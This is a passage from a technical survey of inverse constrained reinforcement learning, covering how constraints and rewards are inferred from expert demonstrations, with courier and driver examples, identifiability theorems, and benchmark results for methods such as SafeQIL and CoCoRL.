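These calculations assume a demonstrator who strays from the best path at a known rate. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) instead assumes an exactly optimal expert and a known reward, and describes the full set of cost functions that would explain the expert's policy. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates this result as three conditions. Each condition compares taking an action once and then following the expert's policy with following that policy from the start.

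| Action | Total reward, compared with the expert's | Total cost required, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Any | Equal |
| The expert never takes it | Higher | Higher |
| The expert never takes it | Equal or lower | Equal or lower |

The courier's shortcut belongs in the second row, since an optimal expert would pass up the extra reward only if taking it broke a constraint.

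The detour by the far corner belongs in the third row, which gives it no extra cost. Her behavior doesn't imply this condition. She would take the same route if the corner were closed, so a large cost there would explain her trips just as well. The condition excludes that cost because these methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior. Observed behavior thus shows that some actions must be costly and others are allowed, but it doesn't determine the rest. The third condition gives those no extra cost by convention.

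When two options are equally good, the inference depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator. Suppose two routes are equally good and the courier uses the same one twenty times. For Scobee and Sastry's slightly random agent, $m$ is one half, and the trips favor a ban on the other route by about a million to one. For an exactly optimal expert, the same trips are no evidence of a ban, because such an expert may break ties in any way, including by habit, as many people do on their way home.

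Yue, Li and Liu also analyze how much data a learner needs. Their learner explores the environment and can observe what the expert would do in each state it reaches, which gives it more information than a fixed set of demonstrations. The number of samples in their guarantee still grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's policy. A prohibition that lowers the expert's reward only slightly is therefore hard to establish here too.

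In their experiments on four grid worlds, where a random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.05, the learned policies came to match the expert's in both reward and cost. But in two of the worlds, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones. The missing constraints made no difference to the expert's best route, as with the diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid.

### Why flexible learners ban too much

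Neural networks make it harder to keep the set of bans small. Anwar and colleagues' network scores every state-action pair separately, so it can represent almost any pattern of bans. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common way to train such a constraint, as a classifier that separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. When a half-trained learner visits a useless state, the classifier receives the same signal as when the learner visits a forbidden one, because in both cases the learner went there and the expert didn't.

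The training loop puts some of the bans in the right places. In the example from Liu and colleagues' survey, a learner first takes the direct path to its goal. The algorithm marks a region on that path as forbidden because the expert never went there, the learner finds its next-best path, and the cycle repeats until the learner's path matches the expert's. The bans fall where an unconstrained agent would go, as Scobee and Sastry's argument requires. But if one cell on the direct path is actually forbidden, nothing in this procedure prevents the algorithm from also marking the permitted cells next to it.

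Some methods then score a whole path by multiplying the scores of its steps, where 1 means certainly safe and 0 means certainly forbidden. Liu and colleagues note in their benchmark paper that a single score near 0 makes the whole path count as a violation. Mild doubts also accumulate, so a path of 100 steps that each score 0.99 scores only 0.37.

Different data can help a learner tell forbidden regions from useless ones. An expert demonstrating several tasks has reasons to visit more places, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses artificial counterfactual paths. Given only demonstrations of one task, a learner can change only how it treats places it knows nothing about.

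### SafeQIL: a ceiling on unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) take that approach in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, with an algorithm called SafeQIL. They argue that judging whole paths makes a learner too cautious, because one unfamiliar step makes everything after it count as unsafe and leaves no incentive to return to safety. They also see the opposite risk, that a large reward can lead the learner through states whose safety scores are near one half. SafeQIL therefore judges each step separately and doesn't try to infer the constraint.

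A classifier estimates the probability $\varphi(s)$ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The algorithm then values each step with a blend of the task reward $r$ and a safety penalty:

$$\varphi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\varphi(s)\big)\ln\varphi(s).$$

In a fully familiar state, this is just the task reward. At $\varphi = 0.5$ it is half the task reward minus 0.35, and at $\varphi = 0.01$ it is almost entirely a penalty of about 4.6. A learner that has left familiar states can still earn task reward by returning to them.

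SafeQIL also puts a ceiling on the estimated long-run value of unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalizes any estimate that exceeds the value of what the demonstrator did there. The ceiling is meant to stop the learner from leaving the demonstrated region to pursue a large reward that doesn't exist. But a safe shortcut that the demonstrator overlooked would have the same ceiling as a forbidden one, so the learner could also miss a real reward.

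Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task from a person using a keyboard. They ran each method with three random seeds and 40 test episodes per seed. The table gives mean reward, followed by mean cost of safety violations, for several methods. The unconstrained learner optimizes only the task reward, the imitation learner earns reward for resembling the demonstrator, and VICRL is the constraint-inference method from Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper.

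| Task | Human | Unconstrained | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

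SafeQIL reduced the cost of violations by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained learner. It also had lower costs than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task, in both configurations tested. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL in the circle task, with about the same reward. In the two car tasks, VICRL had low costs but rewards far below zero, which is the over-caution that SafeQIL is meant to prevent.

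SafeQIL's rewards in the car tasks were also below zero, so it lost less reward than VICRL but still didn't do the tasks well. The human demonstrator earned a good reward with no violations in all four tasks, which shows that the tasks didn't force a choice between earning reward and avoiding violations. The results also varied widely between seeds. In the button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73.

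The evidence for the ceiling itself is weak. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it in the goal task, the mean cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0 and the reward from 5.3 to 4.3. They keep it because the standard deviation of the cost rose from 2.7 to 14.0 without it, but three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Removing the safety penalty did more harm, raising the cost to 45.0 and lowering the reward to 1.1.

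More demonstrations didn't help either. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many in two of the tasks, nearly all the methods generally performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted between recording sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting actions for similar states. If so, habits are also a problem for the likelihood calculation, where $N$ counts independent trips, because twenty trips that follow from one habit may provide little more evidence than a single trip.

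## Recovering the reward when the constraint is known: the entropy-regularized theory

Scobee and Sastry's observer knows the demonstrator's reward and infers where she may not go. Often the constraints are easier to know than the reward. A delivery firm, for example, has its expense policy in writing but may not know how much its couriers care about saving a minute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the dynamics, the cost functions and the thresholds, and tries to recover the reward.

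Suppose the courier now crosses town each morning. She can take the street, a park path that saves one minute, or a toll tunnel that saves two, and her employer pays the toll on at most half of her trips. A minute saved is worth 1 to her, so the three routes have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With an entropy weight of 1 and no limit, she would take the tunnel on 67% of her trips. The limit lowers this to 50%, and she takes the park path on 37% and the street on 13%.

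These frequencies determine exactly what the park path is worth. She takes it 2.72 times as often as the street, so it is worth $\ln 2.72 = 1$. She takes the tunnel 3.72 times as often as the street, which would make it worth 1.31 if she could use it as often as she liked. Because her use of it is limited, it may be worth any amount from 1.31 up.

### Which rewards fit the behavior

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5 describes every reward under which an observed policy is optimal. With entropy regularization, and as long as Slater's condition holds, these are exactly the rewards of the form

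$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + \Big[v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} c_i\,\Psi_i(s,a), \qquad c_i\ge 0.$$

The first term is the gradient of the regularizer, and the second is potential shaping. Together they are Cao and colleagues' result for an agent without constraints. The last term is new, and only active constraints contribute to it. Each contributes its cost function multiplied by any nonnegative number.

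The courier's problem has only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant. If we set the street's reward to 0, the formula gives rewards of $(0,\ 1,\ 1.31 + c)$ for any $c \ge 0$. Her true reward corresponds to $c = 0.69$, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the toll limit. Calculating this multiplier, as in the two-action example, requires knowing the reward, so an observer who is trying to recover the reward can't do it.

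The theorem follows from the definition of an optimal policy. Let $g(s,a)$ be the rate at which the agent's score, including the entropy bonus, rises as it spends more time on a state-action pair. If the policy is optimal, no permitted change in how the agent spends its time can raise the score. A $g$ that consists of potential shaping meets this condition because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. A positive multiple of an active constraint's cost also meets it, because the only changes that would raise the score would push the average cost over the threshold.

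When a constraint is active, the observer therefore cannot tell how strongly the expert wanted to cross it. If the tunnel's reward rises from 2 to 2,000, the courier wants to use the tunnel more, but she already uses it as often as she is allowed. The tunnel's reward also doesn't affect how she chooses between the park and the street on her other mornings, so her behavior stays the same. If the employer instead paid for the tunnel on up to 70% of trips, the limit would be inactive because she would use the tunnel on only 67% of them, and the observer could infer its reward exactly.

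### What entropy regularization rules out

The general version of the theorem has a fourth term, which allows the reward to be lower by any amount for state-action pairs the expert never uses. Whether this term matters depends on the regularizer.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate it with two actions, rewards of 0 and 2, and no cap. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty also discourages always choosing the same action, but here it is too weak, and the agent takes the better action every time. It would do so for any reward gap of 1 or more, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1. An entropy-regularized agent takes the better action 88% of the time, from which the observer can infer that the gap is exactly 2.

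The two regularizers differ in their slope near zero. As an action's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the agent never abandons an action. The squared penalty has a finite slope there, so a large enough reward gap makes the agent drop the worse action.

Any regularizer whose slope becomes infinite at the edge removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity that active constraints create. Several regularizers that researchers use lack this property, including sparse Tsallis entropy, which lets an agent give poor actions zero probability.

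### What a reward needs in order to transfer

If the employer drops the toll limit, the rewards that explained the courier's old habits lead to different predictions. She will take the tunnel on 50% of trips if it is worth 1.31 to her, 67% if it is worth 2, and 98% if it is worth 5.

An observer who ignored the limit and ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward of 1.31, her true reward minus the penalty that matches the limit, and would predict no change. A practical version of this problem arises in robotics. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers demonstrators who can use only a subset of the available actions, possibly an unknown one, while the robot learning from them can use every action.

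Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that inverse reinforcement learning generalizes to a new setting if every reward that fits the expert produces the same behavior there. Their Theorem 4.12 covers all thresholds, including ones too loose to matter, and all dynamics in some neighborhood of the original, however small. If the regularizer is strictly convex and steep in the sense above, inverse reinforcement learning generalizes to all of these settings if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to an added constant.

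One direction is easy, since a constant adds the same amount to every policy's score. For the other, suppose a recovered reward gives the right behavior in all these settings, and consider thresholds so loose that no constraint is active. The formula for rewards then has no cost terms, so under each nearby set of dynamics the recovered reward must differ from the true one by potential shaping alone. Since shaping depends on the dynamics, it is enough to find two nearby sets of dynamics whose shaping terms have only constants in common.

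It begins with two artificial environments that may be far from the original. The states form a line. In the first environment, one action stays put and a second moves one step along the line, and in the other environment the two actions swap roles. Write $s^+$ for the state after $s$, with the last state leading to itself. If functions $v$ and $w$ produce the same shaping in the two environments, then

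$$v(s)-\gamma v(s)=w(s)-\gamma w(s^+), \qquad v(s)-\gamma v(s^+)=w(s)-\gamma w(s).$$

Adding these equations gives $(2-\gamma)\,u(s)=\gamma\,u(s^+)$, where $u = v-w$. Since $u$ must be 0 at the last state, working backward along the line shows that it is 0 everywhere, so $v = w$. The first equation then gives $v(s)=v(s^+)$, so $v$ is constant.

The proof brings the two environments close to the original by mixing a small amount of each into dynamics near the original. The test for shared shaping reduces to whether a determinant is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the mixing weight and is nonzero when the weight is 1, so it can be zero at only finitely many weights. The weight can therefore be chosen arbitrarily small while keeping the determinant nonzero.

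The theorem's requirement is strong because the reward must transfer to both new thresholds and new dynamics. If the dynamics stay the same, shaping remains harmless under any threshold, and the observer only needs to resolve the ambiguity from active constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that small changes in the threshold would be enough to require identifying an unrestricted reward up to a constant, but they leave the proof to future work.

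### The rank condition

With more than one state and no restriction on the reward, a single expert can never provide what the theorem requires, because potential shaping alone leaves too many possible rewards. One option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = \Phi w$, where each column of the matrix $\Phi$ gives one feature's value for every state-action pair. The observer then only has to find the weights $w$.

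Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether this is enough. Let $\Xi = [E-\gamma P,\ \Psi]$ be the matrix whose columns generate all the shaping terms and all the costs, where $E$ copies a function of the state to every action in that state. If

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\ \Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi,$$

then exactly one reward in the class fits the expert. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The ranks add up only if no combination of features other than zero is also a combination of shaping terms and costs. Without such an overlap, any change to the weights changes the reward in a way that neither shaping nor a constraint could hide.

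The courier's problem is small enough to check by hand. If we list the routes in the order street, park, tunnel, shaping contributes the direction $(1,1,1)$ and the toll limit contributes $(0,0,1)$, so $\Xi$ has rank 2. We test three assumptions about her reward in the table.

| Assumed reward | Features | rank $\Phi$ + rank $\Xi$ | rank $[\Phi, \Xi]$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount per minute saved | $(0,1,2)$ | 3 | 3 | Holds |
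| A reward for the tunnel only | $(0,0,1)$ | 3 | 2 | Fails |
| Separate rewards for park and tunnel | $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ | 4 | 3 | Fails |

In the first row, her choices between the park and the street show that a minute is worth 1. The tunnel saves two minutes, so under the assumption it must be worth 2. Her choices alone can't show this because of the toll limit.

If the assumption is wrong, the capped data may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the courier dislikes the tunnel's fumes, so it is really worth only 1.5 to her. She still uses it on half her trips, and the fixed amount per minute still fits her behavior perfectly. The observer would predict that she will take the tunnel on 67% of trips once the limit is removed, but she would take it on only 55%.

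The condition is also stricter than necessary, so a class of rewards that fails it may still transfer well. It includes the costs of inactive constraints, and it allows for cost terms of either sign although only nonnegative multiples can occur. It also rejects any class that contains a constant, even though a constant is harmless.

### A test on a grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these results on a grid of 36 cells, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent ends up in a random neighboring cell. The expert's reward is 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere. Constraints limit the expert to spending at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

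The smaller of the two reward classes compared lets the reward vary only in the 20 boundary cells, and it satisfies the rank condition. The larger class lets the reward vary in all 36 cells and does not satisfy it. This class contains constant rewards and can represent the cost functions, since each cost is 1 in some cells and 0 in the rest.

For each class, the researchers ran constrained and ordinary, unconstrained inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods look for a reward under which no competing policy does much better than the expert, but the constrained method compares the expert only with policies that respect the limits. To separate ambiguity from sampling error, the researchers gave each method the expert's exact occupancy measure. They then trained agents on the recovered rewards, first with the original limits and then without any.

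In the table, "difference" is the sum of absolute differences between the agent's occupancies and the expert's, which can range from 0 to 2. "Loss" is how much worse the agent does on the expert's objective, which includes the entropy bonus.

| Method | Cells where reward can vary | Difference, with limits | Loss, with limits | Difference, without limits | Loss, without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
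| Constrained | 20 | $9.6\times10^{-9}$ | $5.3\times10^{-15}$ | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | $9.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Constrained | 36 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained | 20 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained | 36 | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Constrained learning with the smaller class recovered the reward almost perfectly, as the rank condition predicts. With the larger class it still did well, and it lost only 0.0017 when the limits were removed. The theory implies that much worse rewards in this class would have fitted the expert equally well, so the good result depends on which reward the algorithm happened to find. The algorithm starts from a reward of zero, which may have kept it from adding large rewards in the restricted areas.

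The two unconstrained results show why a good fit can be misleading. The larger class fitted the constrained behavior about ten times better than the smaller one, because it could lower the reward in the restricted areas to imitate the limits. Once the limits were gone, those reductions remained, and the loss was twice as large. (By strong duality, the larger class contains a reward that fits exactly, so its remaining error with the limits in place probably comes from the optimization.)

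The researchers also ran the methods on samples of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, this time bounding the size of the rewards in the 36-cell class. With more data, the policies from constrained learning approached the expert's, but those from unconstrained learning remained far from it, probably because no reward within the bound could account for the limits. With either method, bounding the sum of absolute weights gave rewards much closer to the true one than bounding the sum of squares. The first kind of bound favors rewards that are zero in most cells, and the true reward was zero in all but two.

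Their guarantee for finite data covers only how well the learned policy performs in the original setting. With 36 features no larger than 1, it requires about 23,000 trajectories to come within 0.1 of the expert's score with 95% probability. Even unlimited data from that setting would not determine how the reward transfers to others.

### A second expert, and why the exact condition is fragile

Instead of assuming more about the reward, an observer can watch experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Each expert determines the reward up to shaping under its own dynamics, so together they leave only the shaping terms that both dynamics allow. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test. For two transition laws $P^0$ and $P^1$ on $n$ states, the reward is identifiable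 up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[E-\gamma P^0,\ E-\gamma P^1\big] = 2n-1.$$

Each half of this matrix supplies $n$ directions. Both include the constant reward, so $2n-1$ is the most they can supply together.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Rolland and colleagues, random pairs of transition laws seem to pass the test every time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour help explain this by proving that any pair that fails has passing pairs arbitrarily close to it. But because almost every pair passes, the test can't show which pairs are useful.

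Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of two environments that satisfy the rank condition but are nearly useless for recovering the reward. There are two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

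The opposite reward, which is $-1$ in the good state, fits the behavior in the first environment perfectly, because the agent's choices make no difference there and it acts at random under either reward. In the second environment, with $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an entropy weight of 1, an agent with the true reward takes the better action in the bad state 50.2% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward takes it 49.8% of the time. An observer who knew these probabilities exactly could tell the two rewards apart, but one who had to estimate them would need to watch about 200,000 choices in that state.

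The mistake matters in a third environment, where an agent in the good state can choose whether to stay. An agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with the opposite reward.

### Principal angles

A better test measures how different the two sets of shaping terms are. Rewards form a space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and the shaping terms for a transition law form a subspace of it. Principal angles compare two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

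The first principal angle between the subspaces of two transition laws is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant reward. The second angle, $\theta_2$, measures how close the subspaces come to sharing a non-constant reward. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and in the two-state example it shrinks in proportion to $\beta$.

With finite data, each expert narrows the reward down to a band around the correct set. Two bands that cross at right angles overlap in a small region, but two that are nearly parallel overlap in a long, thin one that contains rewards far from the truth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this picture into a bound. If both experts come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under a recovered reward, then an agent trained on that reward in any environment at all comes within

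$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward. Here $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the regularizer and the problem. The angle multiplies the error by 2 when $\theta_2$ is 90 degrees and by about 13,000 when it is 1 degree. The number of demonstrations they require grows with $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small angle makes it about 16 times as large.

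The other constants make the bound very loose. With entropy regularization, rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an entropy weight of 1, one factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether better constants are possible. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how much data to collect.

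Their experiment supports the comparison. Two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction that sometimes pushed them an extra cell. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased $\theta_2$. As this happened, the recovered rewards got closer to the true reward and transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to a windless grid with reassigned actions.

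The 2024 paper also makes the earlier theorem less discouraging. An unrestricted reward learned from a single expert can't transfer exactly to even slightly different dynamics, but it can transfer approximately if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. Similar dynamics guarantee a small angle, but the known bound is weak. For 36 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the sine of the largest angle is at most 27 times the spectral norm of the difference between the transition matrices, so the bound is informative only when that norm is below about 0.04.

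### Choosing which environments to watch

If some environments are more informative than others, a learner could choose where to watch the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, building on the analysis of fixed dynamics in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The learner has a list of environments and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

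They prove that after the first phase, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the listed environments can reveal, and the length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment that isn't on the list, a further error may remain from parts of the reward that affect behavior there but in none of the listed environments. More demonstrations can't reduce this error.

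In a test on 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that simple cycling reached with 100. This version often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the cells it can reach all have the same reward.

In another test, Villin and colleagues used ten random environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, they measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments. It was 0.126 for the version without the first phase, 0.136 for the full method and 0.196 for cycling. A reward learned in a single environment had a loss of 0.244, which was worse than the 0.200 from copying the expert's policy in one environment and using it everywhere. In this test, then, a reward learned in only one environment transferred worse than a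 policy, although researchers often justify inverse reinforcement learning by arguing that rewards transfer better.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to use a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment to plan in another. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the leading effect of those errors, and they support the comparison with a simulation of sepsis treatment.

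The guarantees for several experts assume that none of them is subject to a constraint. If the same constraint is active for every expert, differences in their dynamics don't remove the ambiguity it creates, because by Theorem 4.5, adding a positive multiple of the constraint's cost to the true reward gives another reward that fits all of them. If the courier moved to a town with a different layout but still used the tunnel on half her trips because of the same limit, the observer would have only a lower bound on the tunnel's value to her. Raising the limit to 70% in the original town would be enough to determine that value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggested learning from experts who differ in both dynamics and constraints as future work.

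## Safe driving learned from drivers with unknown goals

The delivery firm knew its own expense policy and wanted to learn what its couriers cared about, but an observer on a public road usually knows neither all the rules nor the drivers' goals. Drivers at an intersection have different destinations, some are in more of a hurry than others, and the limits they all respect include unwritten customs. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to learn these shared limits, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It doesn't need the drivers' rewards or a model of the dynamics, but it does need many demonstrators, all of whom behave safely.

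CoCoRL infers constraints only from what demonstrators did. If a safe driver does something, the constraints allow it, whatever her reasons were, so the method doesn't depend on why a driver avoided something. Scobee and Sastry instead infer a constraint from the good options that a demonstrator passed up, which requires knowing what would have been good for her.

### From trips to a safe set

The observer first chooses $d$ features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state and action, such as whether the car is speeding. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted averages of these features over time:

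$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

(Lindner and colleagues leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which only changes the units of the thresholds.) This represents each driver as a point in $d$-dimensional space. The observer can estimate the point by averaging over the driver's trips, without knowing how the traffic works.

The method assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features, $\Psi_i = \phi_i\cdot\mathbf{f}$. The observer doesn't know the weights $\phi_i$, the thresholds $b_i$ or how many constraints there are. A policy is safe if $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le b_i$ for every constraint $i$.

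Now take $k$ safe drivers and mix them in proportions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ that add up to one. The mixture's average cost is

$$\phi_i\cdot\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_j) = \sum_j\lambda_j\,\big(\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_j)\big)\;\le\;\sum_j\lambda_j\,b_i = b_i .$$

A weighted average of numbers that are each at most $b_i$ is also at most $b_i$, so the mixture is safe too. A car could carry out the mixture by picking one of the drivers at random before each trip and imitating that driver all the way. This is different from averaging the drivers' actions, which could steer the car straight into an obstacle that one driver passes on the left and another passes on the right.

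The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the drivers' points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. CoCoRL uses this hull as its safe set.

Suppose there are two features, the percentage of time a driver spends speeding and the percentage she spends tailgating. Ana does neither, so her point is $(0, 0)$. Ben speeds 20% of the time and never tailgates, so he is at $(20, 0)$. Cleo never speeds but spends 10% of her time tailgating trucks to save fuel, so she is at $(0, 10)$. Their convex hull is a triangle. A policy that speeds 10% of the time and tailgates 4% of the time lies inside the triangle, because it matches a mixture of 50% Ben, 40% Cleo and 10% Ana. A policy at $(15, 5)$ lies outside the triangle, because no mixture of the three drivers matches it.

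A new policy counts as safe if its totals match those of some mixture of the three, even if it drives like none of them, because by assumption the constraints depend only on those totals.

### Planning for a new goal

To plan for a new reward, CoCoRL converts the hull into inequalities, one for each flat side. Two sides of the triangle only require speeding and tailgating not to be negative. The third, which joins Ben and Cleo, is

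$$\text{speeding} + 2\times\text{tailgating} \le 20.$$

This has the form of an expected-cost constraint, with a cost of 1 for each moment of speeding and 2 for each moment of tailgating. Replacing the unknown constraints with constraints like this one turns the problem into an ordinary CMDP, so any CMDP algorithm can search for the best policy under the new reward.

The inferred constraint may not resemble the real one. If the actual rules limit speeding to 20% and tailgating to 10% independently, the trade-off between them in the inequality above only reflects which drivers were observed. But a new car that obeys the inferred constraint will still be safe.

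Finding the sides of a hull takes much more computation as the number of features grows. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, note that the Quickhull algorithm, which Lindner and colleagues use, takes time on the order of $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 459 demonstrators, that is about 211,000 operations with four features and $4\times10^{26}$ with twenty. The internal activations of language models have too many dimensions for Quickhull, so to apply the same geometry to them, Chen and colleagues train a classifier with a flat-sided boundary on examples labeled safe or unsafe. This requires examples of unsafe behavior, which CoCoRL doesn't need, and the trained boundary lacks CoCoRL's guarantee for mixtures of safe policies.

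### What safe demonstrations guarantee

Theorem 1 in Lindner and colleagues' paper states that every policy in the hull is safe. The proof is essentially the inequality for mixtures, which doesn't involve rewards, so the result holds however inefficient the demonstrators are. A driver who circles the block twice before turning still contributes a valid point, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method her detour would distort the evidence about which streets are closed.

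CoCoRL requires every demonstrator to be safe. If a fourth driver illegally speeds 40% of the time, the hull stretches to $(40, 0)$ and CoCoRL will wrongly treat 40% speeding as safe for everyone. In the likelihood method, a single violation instead removes a true ban.

Like any expected-cost constraint, the guarantee covers only averages. If the real rule concerns the worst trip, the features need to measure that directly.

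An observer also cannot see an average exactly. Estimating one feature of one driver to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about how her trips vary, takes about 4,600 trips under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. Lindner and colleagues extend their guarantee to estimated features. With enough trajectories from each demonstrator, a policy in the estimated hull is very unlikely to exceed a threshold by more than a small margin.

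The hull leaves out many policies that might be safe, but Corollary 1 shows that no method could certify more of them from the same demonstrations. Any policy outside the hull violates the inequality for at least one side. The policy at $(15, 5)$, for example, has a total of 25 against a limit of 20. In a city where the sides of the hull are the actual rules, this policy breaks them, while Ana, Ben and Cleo all obey them. The three may even be driving optimally, if Ana dislikes risk, Ben values speed and Cleo values fuel. The demonstrations don't rule out this city, and a method that certified the policy would be wrong there.

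The corollary is a worst-case result about what the demonstrations alone can establish. Most people would guess that speeding and tailgating have separate limits, since a law that trades one against the other at two to one would be strange, but that guess relies on what they already know about traffic laws.

The hull can also be absurdly restrictive without such knowledge. Suppose Dan, who speeds 20% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time, replaces Ana. The hull of Ben, Cleo and Dan contains only policies for which speeding plus twice tailgating is at least 20%, so it excludes perfectly careful driving. The argument doesn't assume that speeding is bad, and the demonstrations are consistent with a rule against driving too slowly. An observer who knows that reducing speeding or tailgating never causes a violation can add every point below and to the left of the hull without losing the guarantee.

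If the demonstrators are exactly optimal, the observer can also identify some policies that must be unsafe, as Lindner and colleagues discuss in an appendix. The hull of all four drivers is a rectangle with Dan at its outer corner. If a policy at $(30, 20)$ were safe, all its mixtures with the other drivers would be safe too, and Dan would lie in the interior of the safe set. But an optimal driver who cares about either feature never stops in the interior, because he could always go a little further in the direction he prefers. The policy at $(30, 20)$ must therefore be unsafe. A policy at $(25, 5)$ doesn't push any of the four into the interior, so it could be safe or unsafe. CoCoRL avoids both policies when planning.

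The survey by Liu and colleagues calls policies outside the hull constraint-violating. This fairly describes how CoCoRL plans, but without optimal demonstrators, the data only leave the safety of those policies unproven.

### How many drivers are enough

The safety guarantee holds from the first demonstrator, when the hull is a single point. How well the new car can drive depends on how much of the true safe set the hull fills. Theorem 3 gives a rate for this under the stronger assumptions that the drivers' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, that each driver is exactly optimal, and that the new reward comes from the same distribution.

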